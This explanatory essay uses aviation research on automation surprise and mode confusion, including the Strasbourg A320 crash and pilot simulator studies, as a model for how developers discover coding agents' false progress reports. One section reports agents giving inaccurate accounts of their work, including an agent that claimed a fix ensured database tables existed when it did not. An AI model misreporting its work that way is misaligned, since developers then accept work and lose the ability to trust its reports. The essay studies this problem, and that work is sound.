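# Automation surprise as a model for how developers discover coding agents' false progress reports

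## What are automation surprise, mode confusion and an agent's misreport?

Automation surprise is the moment an operator finds that an automated system is doing something other than what they believed it was set to do. The term comes from research on airline pilots in the 1980s and 1990s, when computers had taken over much of the flying and pilots spent more of their time setting targets and watching the result.

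A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and reports back to a software developer. It may report that a fix works, or that a program has passed its tests, when its own records contradict or do not support the claim. Such a claim is a misreport, whether or not the agent intended to mislead.

The pilot and the developer each hand work to a machine, form a belief about what it is doing, and have some means of checking that belief. Either can be wrong for a while without knowing it.

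### Modes and how a cockpit displays them

A mode is a setting that determines how a machine behaves and how it interprets the operator's inputs. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) gives the example of a remote control that works a television, a stereo, a video recorder and a cable box. A viewer presses "VCR" and starts a film. The phone rings and the viewer presses "mute", but nothing happens because "mute" works only in television mode. This is a mode error, an action that would be right in one mode but is taken while the machine is in another.

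An airliner's autopilot has the same structure with far more settings. The *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (French Ministry of Transport and Tourism, 1993) describes a pair of computers on the Airbus A320 that together run the autopilot, manage the flight plan and control engine thrust automatically. Pilots direct these computers in two ways. In "managed" operation, the autopilot follows a flight plan the crew has typed into a keyboard unit between the seats. In "selected" operation, a pilot dials a target, such as a heading, an altitude or a rate of descent, into a panel just under the windscreen, and the autopilot flies to it. Pilots use selected operation when an air traffic controller is steering them by radar, because the controller's headings take the plane off the stored route.

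The same dialled number can mean different things in different modes. An A320 pilot who wants to descend can choose vertical speed mode, in which the number is a rate in feet per minute, or flight path angle mode, in which it is an angle in degrees below the horizontal. The same knob sets either value, and the same small window shows it. A push button in the middle of the panel, some distance from the knob, switches between the modes. The button also changes how the autopilot steers, because vertical speed is always paired with heading (where the nose points) and flight path angle with track (the direction of travel over the ground).

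Pilots check the automation's modes on the flight mode annunciator, the part of each pilot's main display that shows which modes are active and which are armed, meaning ready to take over once some condition is met. When a mode changes on the A320, a white box appears around its name for ten seconds. Airbus's design principle was that pilots should confirm on the annunciator whatever they select on the panel.

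Confirmation matters partly because modes also change without an immediately preceding command. A change that the machine makes this way, by its own logic, is an indirect mode change. For example, if an A320 descending in vertical speed mode gets more than a few knots too fast for its flap setting, the autopilot drops the selected descent rate and reverts to a different mode.

Mode confusion is a mismatch between the mode the operator believes is active and the mode that is actually active. It is a state of belief, whereas a mode error is an act and an automation surprise is a discovery. Degani experienced all three while driving on a rainy night. In slow traffic, he set his car's cruise control to 40 miles per hour. When the rain stopped, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By then he had forgotten that the cruise control was on, and nothing on the dashboard indicated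 it. At his exit he lifted his foot, expecting to coast down the ramp. Just below 40, the cruise control took over again and drove the car into an intersection, which was luckily empty. Lifting his foot was a mode error, since it would have been right with the cruise control off. His belief that it was off was mode confusion. The cruise control's return to active control was an indirect mode change, and the jolt was the automation surprise.

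### The crash near Strasbourg

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an A320 of the French airline Air Inter was approaching Strasbourg from Lyon, in the dark and in cloud, with 96 people aboard. The crew had planned one approach but the controller expected another, and, faced with a delay, the crew changed plans. The new approach required a steady descent from 5,000 feet, beginning 11 nautical miles from a radio beacon near the airport, and the captain briefed the slope as 3.3 degrees. The controller then gave headings to bring the aircraft to the start of the descent. The captain flew them in heading mode, so the paired mode for descent was vertical speed.

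The descent began at the right place. It settled at 3,300 feet per minute.

An angle gives a rate of descent only in combination with a speed:

vertical speed = ground speed × tan(descent angle)

At 140 knots, a typical final approach speed, an airliner covers about 14,180 feet of ground per minute. The tangent of 3.3 degrees is 0.0577, so the correct descent rate is about 820 feet per minute. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism's commission of investigation put it at approximately 800. The aircraft was still flying at about 180 knots when it started down, but even at that speed, ignoring wind, a 3.3-degree angle would have produced only about 1,050 feet per minute.

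The most likely explanation is the shared window. *Airbus A320-111*, a case history of the accident by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, explains that vertical speed mode displayed the rate in hundreds of feet per minute, so 3,300 appeared as "-33", while an angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3". The letters naming the active mode were about a third of the size of the digits. A figure that the captain had worked out as an angle seems to have been entered into the autopilot as a rate.

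The surviving recordings did not include the crew's selections on the panel or the contents of the screens, so the investigators had to infer the settings from the aircraft's motion and from simulations. They were almost certain that the autopilot stayed in the heading and vertical speed pair from the last turn until impact. They could not establish with certainty why the crew commanded that rate, but they rated two explanations "quite probable". In the first, the crew believed that flight path angle mode was active, because the captain had forgotten to switch modes or had pressed an identical nearby button that changes the units of altitude. In the second, the captain knew that he was in vertical speed mode but dialled the briefed figure without thinking about its units. Both would be mode errors, since "33" was the right entry only in flight path angle mode, but the second does not involve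 mode confusion.

The commission also considered a fault in the panel, and judged it very improbable. Reported incidents suggested that crews make a mode-selection error and fail to notice it for some time about once in 100,000 flying hours. The panel fault that would best fit the crash, a corruption of the dialled value on its way to the computer, had a frequency of about one in a million and had been found in only one aircraft. The commission treated these figures as rough orders of magnitude, but they support the same conclusion as the matching digits.

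The A320 hit a mountain 58 seconds after it began its descent, killing 87 people. After about 15 seconds it was descending at more than 1,000 feet per minute, and by about 20 the vertical speed indicator should have turned amber. At 30 seconds the captain noticed that the aircraft was going too fast and extended the airbrakes, without asking why it was speeding up. Both pilots were occupied with the aircraft's lateral position, because the radar headings had left it to the left of the approach course. At 42 seconds the captain said they would have to watch that it didn't descend. The commission could not tell what had prompted the remark, or whether he meant the aircraft. A synthetic voice called out 200 feet one second before the impact, which was at an altitude of 2,620 feet. *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, a synopsis by the German research group RVS, gives the normal altitude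 as 4,300 feet at nine miles from the beacon, less than a mile before the point of impact.

Strictly speaking, the best-known example of mode confusion contains no clear automation surprise, because nothing on the voice recording indicates that either pilot ever worked out what the autopilot was doing. The autopilot was still engaged at the end, and neither pilot had tried to break off the descent.

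The crash also illustrates observability, which is how easily an observer can extract meaning from the available data. The panel and the annunciator both showed the mode's name, and the altimeter and vertical speed indicator were working. But to catch the error in the window, a pilot had to notice a missing decimal point or read the small letters, and the main display did not repeat the selected rate. The FAA describes a later version of the panel in which vertical speed mode shows all four digits, "-3300".

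### Where the term comes from

During the 1980s, the human-factors researcher Earl Wiener surveyed airline pilots and watched them at work. The best-known product of that research is the questions pilots asked about their own automation. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) give an extended version of the list in Wiener's 1989 report, which includes "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" Pilots who asked these questions assumed that the equipment was working and carrying out some instruction, but they could not tell which one.

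Nadine Sarter and David Woods turned these complaints into a research programme, with a 1992 study of pilots' experience in airline operations and a 1994 experiment. The title of their 1995 paper on mode error is a version of the pilots' question. In 1997, Andre and Degani described "automation surprises" as a phrase in common use but ill-defined.

Woods and Sarter credit the definition to Sarter, Woods and Billings (1997), in *Automation surprises*, a chapter in a handbook of human factors. It covers surprise at what the automation fails to do as well as at what it does, so it includes an aircraft that doesn't start its descent when it should. In the accompanying account, a mode error or an indirect mode change, for example, creates a gap between what the crew thinks the automation is set up to do and what it is actually set up to do. The crew doesn't notice the gap until the aircraft behaves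 unexpectedly, which may be too late to recover. Woods and Sarter consider surprises most likely when the automation acts without an immediate command, the feedback is weak, and the crew's mental model (their understanding of how the system behaves) has gaps.

Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, still considers automation surprises a significant safety concern and finds the literature split over how to explain them. One school compares the individual pilot's thinking with a norm, while the other treats understanding as something that people and their equipment build together.

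### What a coding agent does, and what it reports

A session is one recorded stretch of work between a developer and a coding agent. It usually starts with a request in ordinary language, such as "fix this error." The language model inside the agent responds by writing a tool call, an instruction to read a file, change some lines or run a command. The surrounding software runs the call and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next call. This can repeat many times. The software, not the agent, also writes the action log, which records every tool call and its result.

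When the agent finishes or pauses its work, it writes a work report, its own prose account of what it did and achieved. The model composes this report the same way it composes any other text. It can draw on the results of its tool calls, but no mechanism guarantees that the report agrees with them.

Many developers still rely on the report, for reasons that Yang, He and colleagues (2026) describe in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. Developers often hand over a task, do something else and come back to a finished report without having seen the steps. They use the agent's summaries to decide which changes to review closely. In "vibe coding", where people describe what they want and barely review the code, the report may be the main basis for accepting the work. An agent that resumes a long task in a fresh session also depends on reports, because it starts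 from the records that earlier sessions left.

Yang and colleagues call a claim in a report "unfaithful" if the records contradict it or if it goes beyond what the records establish. The lack of a test does not by itself make a claim unfaithful. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 37 per cent of the 435 reports they sampled. This definition separates the quality of the report from the quality of the work, so an agent can report an unfinished job accurately or misdescribe a job it did well.

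Their opening example comes from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions logged with the developers' consent. A developer's program was failing with errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables at start-up. It then reported that the change "ensures tables exist" before two other parts of the program try to search them.

The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent went back to the routine and found the fault only after the developer complained. The routine took a set of instructions in SQL, the standard language for databases, and handled them in chunks. It discarded any chunk that began with a comment, a line of explanation for human readers. Its author may have meant it to skip only the comments, but every chunk began with one, so the routine discarded all of the SQL and had no instructions left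 for creating tables.

The agent had made the edit, and the log recorded it. The misreport was in going from "the program now calls this routine" to "the tables now exist". The developer's complaint was an instance of pushback, a message that corrects, rejects or disputes what the agent did or said. The developer complained after seeing a familiar error message following a restart, not after reading the log or the code.

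The developer's case involved no mode to be confused about. It also differed in what went wrong with the information. As far as the investigators could tell, the displays at Strasbourg were correct but the crew did not take them in. The developer did read the agent's report, but it was wrong. Yet both the crew and the developer carried on with a false belief while the evidence against it was within reach, and the developer gave it up only when the program misbehaved. Does the same account explain both cases?

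## How do pilots find out that the automation is doing something else?

Pilots most often find out when the aircraft does something they did not expect, such as flying through an altitude where it should have levelled off. Woods and Sarter concluded that crews generally discover a wrong belief about the automation from such behaviour rather than from the displays of the automation's state.

Woods and Sarter qualified that conclusion with "it seems" and gave no count of cases. They were summarizing their own simulator studies, along with pilot surveys, incident reports and accident investigations. A proper test would establish what the automation was doing, what the pilots believed, where they looked and when they changed their minds. Simulator experiments come closest to this. In some, the simulated aircraft itself behaved abnormally, and in others the experimenters changed only what the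 screens showed.

### When the aircraft misbehaves

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe an experiment that they published in a journal the following year. Twenty airline pilots each flew 60 minutes from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had experience on the aircraft and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits, while six were finishing their training on it. An instructor in the other seat acted as second pilot and air traffic controller. An observer behind them triggered failures and noted the pilot's actions on a prepared sheet. The experimenters did not record video because few airline pilots would have volunteered to be filmed.

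Much of the session tested what pilots knew. Before take-off, for instance, the experimenters asked them how they would abort a take-off at 40 knots. Sixteen of the 20 did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle, the system that controls engine thrust. If it stayed connected at that speed, it would push the thrust levers forward again after the pilot pulled them back. Such answers show that a pilot's mental model is wrong, but not how the pilot would have discovered the error in flight.

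In one task, some pilots did discover that the automation was not doing what they expected. The instructor cleared them to land and asked them to set up the automatic approach mode. On this aircraft, the pilot must first select a lower altitude, or the autopilot holds the one already selected. Eight of the 20 pilots engaged the mode without doing this and were surprised when the aircraft did not start down. Five of the eight were experienced on the 737-300.

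Mode errors and automation surprises still occurred with later automation. Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, found both in a full-mission simulation on the Airbus A320, which covered a whole flight with its usual duties. There also seemed to be more situations in which pilots could step in late or not at all when the automation did something undesirable. Sarter and Woods suggested that this might be because the A320's systems act more on their own and are more closely linked to one another.

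Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, measured how late pilots notice that the automation is doing something else, in an MIT experiment modelled on the Strasbourg crash. Twelve airline pilots, none of whom had flown an A320, each made a series of landing approaches in a simulator. They watched mainly through a head-up display, a glass plate in the pilot's forward view. It showed speed, altitude, descent rate and direction of flight, but not the autopilot modes, which appeared lower down, on the main display and the selection panel. Each pilot called out the settings they wanted, and an experimenter acting as second pilot entered them.

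On the fourth approach, the pilot asked for a descent angle as usual, but the experimenter secretly selected vertical speed. The aircraft descended at 3,200 feet per minute instead of at an angle of 3.2 degrees. Because the experimenter had introduced the error, there was no doubt about what the pilot believed or which mode was active.

One pilot noticed the steep nose-down attitude at once and asked for the correct mode. Another took manual control after losing about 1,500 feet. Six took over after losing about 2,800 feet, roughly 500 feet above the ground. Four never acted, and their simulated aircraft hit the ground. At 3,200 feet per minute, losing 2,800 feet takes more than 50 seconds, and at Strasbourg an aircraft that lost that much height would have hit the mountain.

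Yet all 12 pilots had commented on the high descent rate at the time. Some, still assuming that the autopilot was flying an angle, asked for a slightly shallower one or for the speed brakes, which the captain at Strasbourg had also extended. Eight pilots acted. When asked afterwards why, five named the descent rate, two the nose-down picture on the head-up display and one the rising speed. Only two pilots noticed the mode displays, both after they had acted. Only the first pilot identified the wrong mode before the run ended.

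This result complicates the account in Woods and Sarter. Every pilot noticed from the aircraft's behaviour that something was odd, but only one identified the cause from it. Many hesitated to intervene because they were confused or because they thought the requested angle required a steep descent. A pilot can use a false belief to explain strange behaviour for some time before giving up the belief.

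The delays may not generalise to airline flying. The pilots were new to the head-up display and to flight path angle mode, and they had no real colleague beside them. Johnson and Pritchett expected a two-person crew to recognise the problem sooner. The simulator, which ran on two graphics workstations, also could not reproduce the feel of an aircraft pitching down. The comparison between cues was biased because the experimenters had told the pilots that the study was about how soon they could see the runway. They did this so that the pilots would look through the head-up display, which showed the descent rate but not the mode.

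### When only the display changes

A fairer test of the displays is an event in which the aircraft flies on normally and only the screen shows the problem. The 737-300 experiment included one. At about 3,000 feet on the final approach, the observer cut off the glideslope, the radio beam that marks the correct path down to the runway. The glideslope indication and the bars that guide the pilot along it vanished from the main display. The aircraft kept descending at the same rate, so pilots could not detect the problem from its motion.

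Some pilots took several minutes to notice that a symbol had disappeared, although they were looking straight at the display. Sarter and Woods did not time the delays precisely, but an airliner descending at an ordinary 750 feet per minute loses 3,000 feet in four minutes, so the slowest pilots would have used up much of the approach. Sarter and Woods concluded that removing a symbol is a poor way to signal a fault. An incorrect symbol might have been easier to notice.

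Nadine Sarter, Randy Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tested that possibility in an eye-tracking study published in 2007. Mumaw described the design in *What's it doing now?* (2000), a talk given when the team had just finished collecting its data. Ten captains and ten first officers from two American airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, each made a one-hour flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a 747-400 simulator. An experimenter acted as the second pilot.

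The team built several traps into the flight. Changes of runway, altitude and heading took the automation out of its planned modes, and the pilot had to bring it back. The team also cut the glideslope signal during the approach, as in the earlier experiment. The pilot also had to enter a new cruising altitude. Sarter (2024), in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, a review for the FAA, explains that this entry switched the automation to a mode in which the aircraft would not begin its descent at the planned point unless the pilot took a further step. The error arose during the cruise, but the aircraft would give no sign of it until the descent was due.

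In three other events, one in the climb and two in the descent, the experimenters made the mode display show a pitch or engine thrust mode that did not belong in that phase of flight. The aircraft's behaviour did not change. Between 10 and 12 pilots looked at the display in each event, but only one pilot, in one event early in the descent, realised that the mode was wrong.

So pilots looked at a false indication more than 30 times in total but recognized that it was false only once. Pilots sometimes miss a mode because they never look at it, but most of these pilots looked and still missed it, partly because of the display and partly because of what they understood about the modes.

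The cruise-altitude event shows that a mode can be wrong for many minutes while the aircraft is exactly where it should be. During that time, pilots can find the error only on the display, so it is risky to trust airspeed, altitude and flight path over a two- or three-letter label. On this occasion, all three were as they should have been, so pilots who trusted them were right to carry on and arguably missed nothing important.

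Diez and colleagues found something similar using a different method, in a 2001 study that Sarter summarises. They interrupted five Boeing 777 pilots six times during simulated flights and asked them to recall what the instruments had shown. The pilots remembered altitude, airspeed, engine power and position well. They could report whether some mode was engaged, but could not remember which one. Five pilots is a very small sample, though the test did not depend on pilots reacting to a planted fault.

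### How often pilots look at the modes

In the 747-400 study, pilots spent 31 per cent of their time looking at the main display as a whole, 25 per cent at the navigation map and 2.5 per cent at the flight mode annunciator. In an earlier study, from 1999, Huettig and colleagues tracked the flying pilot's eyes in four Airbus A340 crews and found that the annunciator's share was 4.7 per cent. In both studies, pilots preferred to look at what Sarter calls raw data, the readings of what the aircraft is actually doing.

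These shares are weaker evidence of inattention than they seem. Pilots in the 747-400 study glanced at the annunciator for an average of 0.4 seconds at a time. If that held throughout the hour, 2.5 per cent of the time is about 225 glances, or one every 16 seconds. Pilots have no reason to stare at an annunciator, because it shows nothing new for long stretches. Whether they look when a mode changes matters more than how long they look in total.

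In 2006, Björklund and colleagues measured how often pilots look at the annunciator after the automation changes mode. Twelve professional pilots flew from Amsterdam to London in a motion simulator with Boeing 737 displays, and the automation changed mode 418 times. The pilots looked at the annunciator within 10 seconds of 47 per cent of the changes and 10 to 20 seconds after another 13 per cent. They never checked the remaining 40 per cent.

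Pilots were about as likely to check a mode change that the automation made by itself (an indirect change) as one they had commanded. This weakens any explanation of automation surprise that relies mainly on pilots missing indirect changes, since they also failed to confirm their own selections. Indirect changes still cause more trouble, perhaps because a pilot at least knows that a commanded change was supposed to happen.

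The 40 per cent figure seems to describe the changes that one pilot missed, because the flying pilot checked 56 per cent of changes and the other pilot 65 per cent, an average of about 60. The share that both pilots missed would be smaller, unless they always missed the same changes.

A newer study found more frequent checking. In 2015, Dill and Young recorded ten airline crews flying approaches in a NASA simulator, with bad weather, equipment failures and unexpected clearances. At least one of the two pilots was looking at the annunciator for about 12 per cent of the flight. The flying pilot looked at it every 9.5 seconds on average and the monitoring pilot every 4.1 seconds. These figures differ from the older ones partly because the study counted looks by either pilot and covered only approaches, a busy phase in which modes matter a great deal. Even so, they contradict the idea that pilots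 hardly ever look at the annunciator.

Eye-tracking cannot show whether pilots take in what they see. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, point out that a person can look at an indication without becoming aware of what it means, and can also know something without having looked at it. For instance, a pilot might have heard a colleague read the mode aloud.

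Researchers have therefore begun to judge monitoring by its results. Billman, Mumaw and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Training and Flight Director Use on Pilot Monitoring Performance*, tested 19 Boeing 737 first officers in simulated flights with planted problems, before and after a short training session. They scored the pilots' actions and the aircraft's state, and also recorded eye movements. Monitoring improved modestly after the training.

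Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, observes that researchers have mostly studied individual pilots in the flying role and have rarely studied how a crew monitors together. The 737-300, MIT and 747-400 experiments share this weakness, because the person in the other seat was working for the experimenters. An airliner carries a second pilot partly to catch what the first one misses, and none of the three measured how often that happens.

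### What pilots report from real flights

Voluntary incident reports come from complete crews on ordinary flights. *Understanding Automation Surprise* (Trippe and Mauro, 2015) examines reports that airline crews filed in 2012 with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, the American database of such reports. A deliberately broad search for terms such as "autopilot" and "flight management system" returned 558 reports. In 234 of them, the automation did something that surprised the pilots. The paper breaks each account into what led to the surprise, what the surprise was, who detected it and what they did next.

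In a typical case, an air traffic controller tells the pilot to change the route, the pilot makes a mistake typing the change into the flight computer, and some time later the aircraft turns the wrong way. Trippe and Mauro could identify the trigger in 213 cases, and in 66 per cent of those it was a pilot's error in operating the automation. More than half of those errors happened while the pilot was trying to comply with air traffic control. The surprise could come much later. About 55 per cent of surprises occurred during arrival and approach, and the researchers suggest this is partly because pilots use the automation heavily then and run into problems that had been dormant earlier in the flight.

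These reports provide the count that Woods and Sarter lacked. The aircraft's behaviour surprised the crew in 170 cases, or 73 per cent. In 21 of these, the pilots noticed an unexpected movement of the controls before it had much effect. In the other 149, or 64 per cent of the whole sample, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed.

In the remaining 63 cases, the automation itself surprised the pilots, for example when the autopilot disconnected or data vanished from the flight computer. So cockpit indications do sometimes come first. But only 10 of the 234 surprises were just an unexpected mode change, which is the event the annunciator is meant to show.

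Pilots detected the problem first 78 per cent of the time. In another 20 per cent of cases, air traffic controllers spotted it before them or at the same moment. Controllers were first in 63 per cent of course deviations, compared with 24 per cent of altitude deviations and 12 per cent of deviations from the planned climb or descent path.

The likely explanation for the course deviations is that 71 per cent of them started with the pilots' own actions. When a crew enters the wrong route, the autopilot follows it exactly and the aircraft stays on the line drawn on the crew's map, so nothing in the cockpit shows a discrepancy. The controller can compare the radar picture with the route the crew was supposed to fly. In these cases crews learned about the error over the radio from someone outside the cockpit who had separate information, rather than from their displays or by noticing the aircraft's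 behaviour themselves.

These percentages are not rates for flying in general. The reports cover only surprises that somebody noticed, and records of coding sessions have the same gap. The 78 per cent is therefore the pilots' share of the errors that somebody caught, not of all errors. The reports are also the pilots' own accounts, from which the researchers often had to infer the sequence of events. Where a pilot blamed faulty equipment, the report rarely had enough information to confirm it.

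Voluntary reports will also contain too few of the errors that displays caught. A pilot has much more reason to report straying from an assigned altitude than selecting the wrong mode, reading its name on the annunciator two seconds later and correcting it before the aircraft moves. This second gap biases the 64 per cent in the other direction, so it probably exaggerates how much crews depend on the aircraft's behaviour.

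Simulators close the first gap, because the experimenters know what they planted. They could count the pilots who looked at a false mode label and flew on. On an airline flight, a false label that didn't affect the aircraft would not have appeared in any incident database. But researchers choose the simulated events to be difficult. Woods and Sarter describe the evidence as a funnel, in which full simulations readily expose breakdowns between crews and automation, airline operations produce them occasionally and mostly without consequences, and a small number contribute to accidents. A failure rate measured in simulations therefore doesn't apply to accidents.

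There is good evidence that once a wrong setting gets past the crew's first check, they usually discover it from the aircraft's behaviour. How many wrong settings crews catch on the displays before that point is still unknown. Incident reports mostly leave out these early corrections, and the simulator studies planted errors instead of waiting for natural ones. Settling the question would require a count of how often crews on ordinary flights notice a wrong mode on the annunciator and correct it before the aircraft responds.

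## Why do pilots miss what the displays show?

Pilots miss what the displays show partly because nothing prompts them to look at the right moment, and partly because a mode label means little to a pilot who has no reason to doubt it. Failing to look can't be the whole reason, since most of the pilots who looked at a false label in the 747-400 study flew on. Researchers largely agree on how pilots come to have wrong beliefs about the machine's state, but they disagree about why pilots then fail to notice, especially about whether too much trust in the automation is to blame.

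### How the three conditions work together

The three conditions that Woods and Sarter name are unprompted action by the automation, gaps in the pilot's mental model and weak feedback. They are dangerous in combination because each removes something that could have made up for the others. A pilot who has just given a command knows when to check for its effect, but has no such cue when the automation changes mode by its own logic. The pilot could still work out that a change was due, but only with a complete mental model. Otherwise the pilot depends on the display to attract attention, and if it doesn't, keeps the false belief until the aircraft does something that contradicts it.

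Indirect mode changes depend on how the system interprets earlier inputs, on its internal logic, and on conditions it senses, such as altitude. Many result partly from a command the pilot gave earlier. For example, a pilot sets a target altitude at the start of a climb, and a minute or two later the autopilot changes mode by itself to level off there. The pilot wanted the aircraft to level off, but may not know that this involves a mode change, or what else the change affects.

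Indirect changes cause more trouble than commanded ones, although pilots check both about equally often. A likely reason is that an indirect change can alter what the pilot's next input will do, so an input that was right a second ago can be wrong even though the pilot has done nothing since. Woods and Sarter describe a mode error as a joint breakdown, which requires both a user who has lost track of the current configuration and a system that interprets the same input differently in different configurations.

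Airline pilots commonly have gaps in their mental models of the automation. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that their courses taught a set of basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest on the job. Airlines differed on which modes were basic, and modes with the same function had different names on different aircraft. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five examples of unexpected automation behaviour. Between 19 and 86 per cent gave a complete and correct explanation, depending on the event, so some of the automation's behaviour must be much harder to understand than the rest. A pilot who meets one of the harder cases in flight also has less time to think about it than the study's participants did.

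### Available data and observable data

After an accident, reviewers often remark that all the necessary data was available and ask why nobody put it together. Woods and Sarter answer that availability means only that the data exists somewhere in some form. Observability depends on the data, the person looking and the situation. For example, the same three letters on a display can be informative or meaningless, depending on what the pilot expects at that point in the flight. Woods and Sarter judge a display by whether it helps people notice things they were not looking for.

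Problems are hard to spot on the flight mode annunciator, which shows the current configuration in a few abbreviations. A pilot has to know what the abbreviations should be at that moment, and one who misunderstands the automation may not know. The annunciator also shows little about what will happen next. One pilot told Woods and Sarter that "changes can always sneak in unless you stare at it". The navigation map shows what comes next much better, because it draws the route ahead of the aircraft and a pilot can compare it with the intended route at a glance. In 1998, Woods and Sarter knew of no equally good picture of the planned climb or descent.

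Sometimes the display doesn't show the necessary data at all. Andre and Degani analysed the cruise control that drove Degani's car into an intersection, and found two states in which the controls looked exactly the same. In one, the driver had switched the system on but had not set a speed, and in the other, the driver had set a speed and was temporarily overriding it with the accelerator. When the driver lifted their foot, the car slowed down in the first state, but in the second the cruise control took over again at the set speed. Even a driver who understood the system perfectly could not tell from the controls which would happen, and had to remember whether they had set a speed.

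Automation can also hide the aircraft behaviour that pilots rely on to discover their mistakes. If ice builds up unevenly on the wings, or an engine loses power, the autopilot can keep correcting for the imbalance without showing that it is doing so. The aircraft flies normally until the autopilot nears the limit of what it can correct, and the crew then has to take over late and unprepared. A human colleague at the controls would probably have mentioned that the aircraft was getting harder to fly.

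These problems get worse when the crew is busy. Woods and Sarter's escalation principle holds that crews must process more information as trouble grows or events speed up. Unusual situations require more monitoring, communication and reprogramming of the automation, all at once. A display that a pilot can interpret with a little thought during the cruise may therefore be useless in a hurried climb.

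### The altitude capture that failed to arm

In 1995, Everett Palmer of NASA described a case with all three conditions. It came from a study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) retells the case and analyses it mathematically.

The autopilot's pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs. In vertical speed mode, it climbs at a rate the pilot sets, and in airspeed mode, it climbs at whatever rate keeps the chosen speed. Neither mode stops the climb at a chosen altitude, so the pilot must also arm a separate function called altitude capture. When the aircraft gets close to that altitude, the autopilot switches to a levelling-off mode, which flies a smooth curve into level flight. At the same time, it disarms altitude capture, which was needed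 only to trigger the switch.

The crew had abandoned a landing and levelled at 2,100 feet when the controller cleared them to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 feet, which armed the autopilot to capture that altitude, and selected a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute. He then called for the flaps to be retracted, followed by the slats. As the plane passed 4,000 feet, he pressed the button for airspeed mode. Three seconds later the autopilot switched to the levelling-off mode, "ALT" vanished from the annunciator's "armed" window, and "ALT CAP" appeared in the pitch window.

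A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. This put the autopilot back into vertical speed mode, now with no capture armed. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said. He pressed the altitude hold button and switched off the autothrottle, and the aircraft levelled at about 5,500 feet with an altitude warning sounding.

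A tenth of a second was too short for anyone to read the annunciator and stop the hand on the wheel, but the "armed" window then stayed blank for the rest of the climb. At 4,000 feet per minute, 900 feet takes about 14 seconds, which was enough time to see the blank window but not much to work out what it meant.

The captain's explanation was also wrong, because the capture had armed. It disarmed when the aircraft began to level off, and his own input then cancelled the levelling-off. The surprise made him realize what the aircraft was doing, but his remark suggests he still didn't understand how it had happened. A pilot who believes the capture failed to arm will check the arming more carefully next time, but that check would not have helped here.

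### Where the pilot's model and the autopilot part

A state machine is a list of the states a system can be in, with a rule for which state each input leads to. It can describe an autopilot or a pilot's understanding of one. Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999) wrote one of each kind for this case and compared them in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*.

They gave the pilot a simple and sensible model with three states:

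- H: holding an altitude
- C: climbing, and due to level off at the chosen altitude
- N: climbing, with no limit

In this model, the pitch mode controls how the aircraft climbs, and the capture controls whether it stops climbing. Turning the vertical speed wheel during a climb therefore leaves C and N unchanged.

The autopilot has four states. H and N are the same as before, but the pilot's single state C corresponds to two states of the machine: A, in which the capture is armed, and L, in which the levelling-off mode is flying the curve. To compare the two machines, let r be the rule that translates each autopilot state into the pilot's terms:

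r(H) = H, r(N) = N, r(A) = C, r(L) = C

The pilot's belief is correct as long as r(autopilot state) equals the state of the pilot's model. Mode confusion is any situation in which the two differ. Starting from level flight, this sequence of inputs produces one:

| Input | Autopilot | Autopilot in the pilot's terms | Pilot's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot selects vertical speed | N | N | N |
| Pilot arms altitude capture | A | C | C |
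| Aircraft nears the chosen altitude | L | C | C |
| Pilot selects vertical speed again | N | N | C |

The pilot's expectation and the aircraft's behaviour diverge at the fourth input. The indirect mode change at the third input does no harm by itself, because the aircraft is still going to level off as the pilot believes. It becomes harmful because the vertical speed wheel, which alters only the climb rate in state A, also cancels the levelling-off in state L.

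A mental model may leave things out without causing trouble. The pilot can safely treat A and L as one state if every input has equivalent results in both. The condition is that, for any input x,

r(next state from A after x) = r(next state from L after x)

The simplification fails for the vertical speed input because the left side is C and the right side is N. Degani's cruise control fails in a similar way.

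The confusion began when the captain turned the wheel, and the surprise came at 5,000 feet. In between, the aircraft climbed as it would have if the captain had been right, so there was little sign of the mistake until the aircraft should have begun to level off.

Rushby gave both descriptions to a program that tries every possible sequence of inputs, a technique called model checking. It found this sequence in about a quarter of a second. Rushby then tried a correction that other researchers had proposed, which kept the capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. The program found a new mismatch, in which pressing altitude hold disarmed the capture in the autopilot but not in the pilot's model. After he removed that mismatch, the program found another. If the pilot pressed the capture button a second time during the levelling-off, the capture disarmed but the aircraft levelled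 off anyway. After a further change, the search found no mismatch. Even a careful pilot could run into each of these problems, because the design behaves differently from a reasonable description of it.

In a further test, Rushby added a forgetful pilot, whose belief about the capture could flip at random. He also added a light that was on exactly when the capture was armed, and made the pilot correct the belief from the light before every action. With the corrected autopilot, no action then left the pilot's belief different from the machine's actual state. But this imaginary pilot always reads the light instantly and correctly. The captain in the simulator had a similar indication, which changed a tenth of a second before he acted.

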